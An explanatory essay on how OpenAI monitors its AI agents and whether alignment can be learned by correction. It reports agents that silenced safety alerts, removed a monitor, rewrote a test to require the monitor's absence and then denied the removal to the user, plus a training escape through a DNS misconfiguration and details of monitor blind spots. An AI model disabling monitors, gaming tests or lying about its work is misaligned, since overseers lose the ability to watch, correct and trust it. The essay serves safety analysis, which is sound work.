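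Random audits can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring starts with probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, so it also sends the second model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. At that rate, the probes would have to miss 59 cases of a new misbehaviour before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one, and the second model would still have to recognise it.

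The sample also doesn't test the reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. To estimate what the reviewer misses there, OpenAI would need people or a separate investigation to check a random sample of the traffic the reviewer clears.

### The September alert and the 11-day pause

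A real escape in September 2026 is better evidence than the replay because it was a new incident. During training, a model got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

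Detecting the escape in 15 minutes shows that the monitoring can work on a live system and that somebody was ready to respond. But this detection time covers only an escape that the monitors caught. If they had missed two others that month, the record would look the same.

OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning for 11 days and resumed on October 1. The pause was much longer than the 18 minutes between the breach and the human review, so the company had time to act on what it had learned. But the length of a pause is poor evidence that the repair will hold. OpenAI had already paused the training of its latest models for two weeks in August to strengthen the same kind of defences, and the September escape still happened.

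A more direct test is to attack the repaired system in ways its designers did not plan for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the attackers found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI can study each of these failures before it happens in training. The attackers might share blind spots with the models they test, but they could also find routes that human testers would miss.

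### Agents that weakened their monitors

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. OpenAI published its account on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

In the first incident, on October 3, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' Slack feedback into evaluation tasks and told it not to post anything on Slack. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech report, notes that 82 more messages followed before the agent applied this instruction to automatic security alerts. A subagent, to which it had delegated part of the work, had warned against suppressing the alerts. The main agent first agreed, then changed its mind. The subagent emptied the alerts' recipient list. The monitor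 kept recording findings, but nobody received them.

Three days later, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes how Astra passed the job to a subagent with the looser instruction to include monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. The reference had no monitor, so the agents removed it and replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether Astra had removed the monitor, it said no.

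Neither run stopped automatically, and OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating. The agents themselves were still monitored, because Codex monitoring runs in the service that handles the model's requests, where an agent can't reach it. The weakness was in the programs the agents edited or launched. According to SMARTmania, monitoring is easier to switch off in evaluations because OpenAI doesn't require it for weaker models. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring turned off.

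The fifth condition therefore has to protect the monitor and also the list of people who receive alerts, the tests that check for a monitor, and every new process that an agent can start.

OpenAI doesn't know why its agents disabled their monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives the two explanations under consideration. Either the models were overzealous in following instructions, or they have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The difference matters for recall, the share of harmful tasks that the monitor catches. If 20 of 10,000 tasks are harmful and the monitor catches 16 of them, recall is 80%. An agent that disables monitoring in ten tasks out of overzealousness will mostly pick harmless ones, and recall will barely change. If the agent does it to hide harm, all ten could be among the 16. The monitor would then catch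 only six harmful tasks, and recall would fall to 30%, while 99.9% of all tasks were still monitored.

OpenAI plans to distinguish between the explanations by building paired evaluations, rerunning agents from the same point and examining their internal activity. For example, a pair could give an agent the same ambiguous instruction about a safety monitor and about an ordinary logging tool. If the agent removed the safety monitor more often than the logging tool, general overzealousness would be a less convincing explanation.

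The problem may extend beyond these two incidents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to review public records of coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of them. It defines monitor evasion as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. That rate depends on the judges' accuracy and doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

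OpenAI has instructed Auto-Review, an AI system that checks its coding agents' actions, to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to shut down any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. The shutdown rule is probably the stronger protection, because Auto-Review has to recognise every form of attempt, while the rule only requires checking whether a working monitor is present. Agents would still have to be prevented from changing that check.

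### The case for learning by correction

OpenAI bases its case for iterative deployment on its experience with the long-running model. Limited use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed and let it address them before widening access. But OpenAI also recognises in *How we measure alignment* that some failures are too serious to risk in deployment. It searches for these with auditor agents, which alter tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour.

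In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman makes a more ambitious argument for trial and error. His proposal covers early systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. He doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough, in the time available, to predict whether a particular training method will work, so he would have developers combine an imperfect method with many largely independent ways to detect failure.

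1. Train a model with the best current methods.
2. Audit it several times during training with different tools, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and examination of the model's internal workings.
3. If a warning sign appears, find its approximate cause.
4. Return to an earlier stage of training, address the cause and try again.
5. Release the model when the warning signs are gone, keep monitoring, and return to step 3 if new ones appear.

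The proposal depends on the process reaching a model without warning signs after a reasonably small number of attempts, and on such a model being very likely to be aligned. The second condition is harder to check. Suppose six independent tests each catch 60% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. A misaligned model then passes all six with probability 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. The chance that a passing model is misaligned also depends on how often training produces misaligned models.

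| Share of attempts that are misaligned | Chance that a model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3.6% |
| 99.9% | 80% |

If training almost never works, most models that pass are misaligned ones the tests missed. The tests also have to fail independently. If one misaligned model in ten could get past all six tests, the figure in the first row would rise from 0.4% to about 9%.

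Bowman accepts both problems. Each repetition selects slightly for models that evade the tests, and he says the severity depends partly on how common misalignment was to begin with. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the tests he has in mind could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without making the tests much less reliable, but with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions might be too many. He also recommends that researchers deliberately build misaligned models to see whether any can pass, although failing to build one that passes would be only indirect evidence of safety.

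Some critics of OpenAI doubt that companies will find causes instead of patching symptoms. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, was glad that the company had paused its long-running model but warned that repeatedly patching "the marginal issue" amounts to "sitting on a time bomb". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the Hugging Face report, objects that OpenAI confuses mitigating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it. OpenAI had found that the instructions and software around its public models could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That reduction is useful, but the same model may still misbehave without those protections, as the July evaluations showed.

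Bowman's method also calls for treating the cause of a problem, not just hiding its first symptoms. OpenAI tried to do this by training models to remember instructions better. Its October change to Auto-Review blocks a behaviour that the company can't yet explain. This is reasonable as a temporary measure, but it leaves step 3 unfinished.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that trial and error will fail once AI systems are so capable that a misaligned one could kill everyone. At that point, he argues, developers have to succeed on their first critical attempt. He accepts that they can learn from weaker systems whose mistakes are survivable, and he thinks people would eventually solve alignment if they had unlimited retries.

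Developers also can't train a system by letting it fail in dangerous situations and correcting it, because the first failure would be fatal. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects a large distribution shift between the two. He also thinks many of the worst problems won't appear naturally in weaker systems. For instance, a system might behave well only while it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving. A long record of successful corrections would then be no evidence of how it would behave once it was stronger.

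In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers need to get alignment right on the first critical attempt. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can't learn how to do so from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can produce similar failures on a small scale, study them and see which remedies work. Christiano also expects less powerful AI systems to speed up research, including safety research, before any system can decisively overpower humanity.

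He concedes that weaker systems won't force developers to solve the problem or make it obvious which small failures resemble the dangerous ones, so a company could continue without a solution. He thinks this makes the institutional problem much harder but affects the scientific one less.

Both men accept that the sixth condition fails at some point. They disagree about whether lessons from survivable failures will still apply to the first system whose failure would be unsurvivable, which is a question about the fourth condition. If capabilities grow in small steps and failures look similar from one step to the next, a developer can learn most of what it needs in advance. It may learn little from earlier corrections if the last step is large, or if systems conceal the relevant failures until they can act on them.

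Bowman's view is close to Christiano's for systems with roughly human abilities. Beyond that level, he expects both of his hypotheses to start to fail, because alignment will become harder and models might find ways past the tests that no human tester would think of. He hopes that trustworthy early systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. His answer therefore depends on the process working at least once on systems still weak enough for people to check.

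The Hugging Face incident gives Christiano some support, because smaller versions of the behaviour appeared weeks before the attack. It also illustrates his concession, since OpenAI had some of that evidence and didn't act on it in time. Yudkowsky could reply that these agents made little effort to hide, discussing their plans openly in their reasoning and on the message board, so their failures may be a poor guide to a system that conceals its intentions. More incidents like this would not settle the disagreement. Experiments in which researchers deliberately train models to hide bad intentions, and a separate team tries to detect them, would be more relevant, but they would not show whether methods that work on today's models would work on much more capable ones.
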